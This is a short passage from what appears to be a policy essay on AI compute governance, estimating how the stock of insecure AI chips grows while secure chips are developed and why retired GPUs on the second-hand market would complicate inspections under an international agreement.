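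The same growth means that any delay in developing secure chips would add many more insecure ones. With the total doubling every nine months, the stock of insecure chips would quadruple during an 18-month project, from about 50 million H100-equivalents to 200 million. Over four years it would grow about fortyfold, unless shortages of memory or electricity slowed it first. Once secure chips were in production, they would soon outnumber the insecure ones, but the insecure ones would still exist.

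Retirement will not quickly remove chips made before an agreement. Epoch AI found that the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. Companies replace chips because newer ones do more work per dollar and per watt, but that matters less to a state that wants one secret model. As companies replace Hopper and later Blackwell, many cheap and still powerful GPUs will reach the second-hand market. Inspectors would need to track each one to its next owner or watch it being destroyed.
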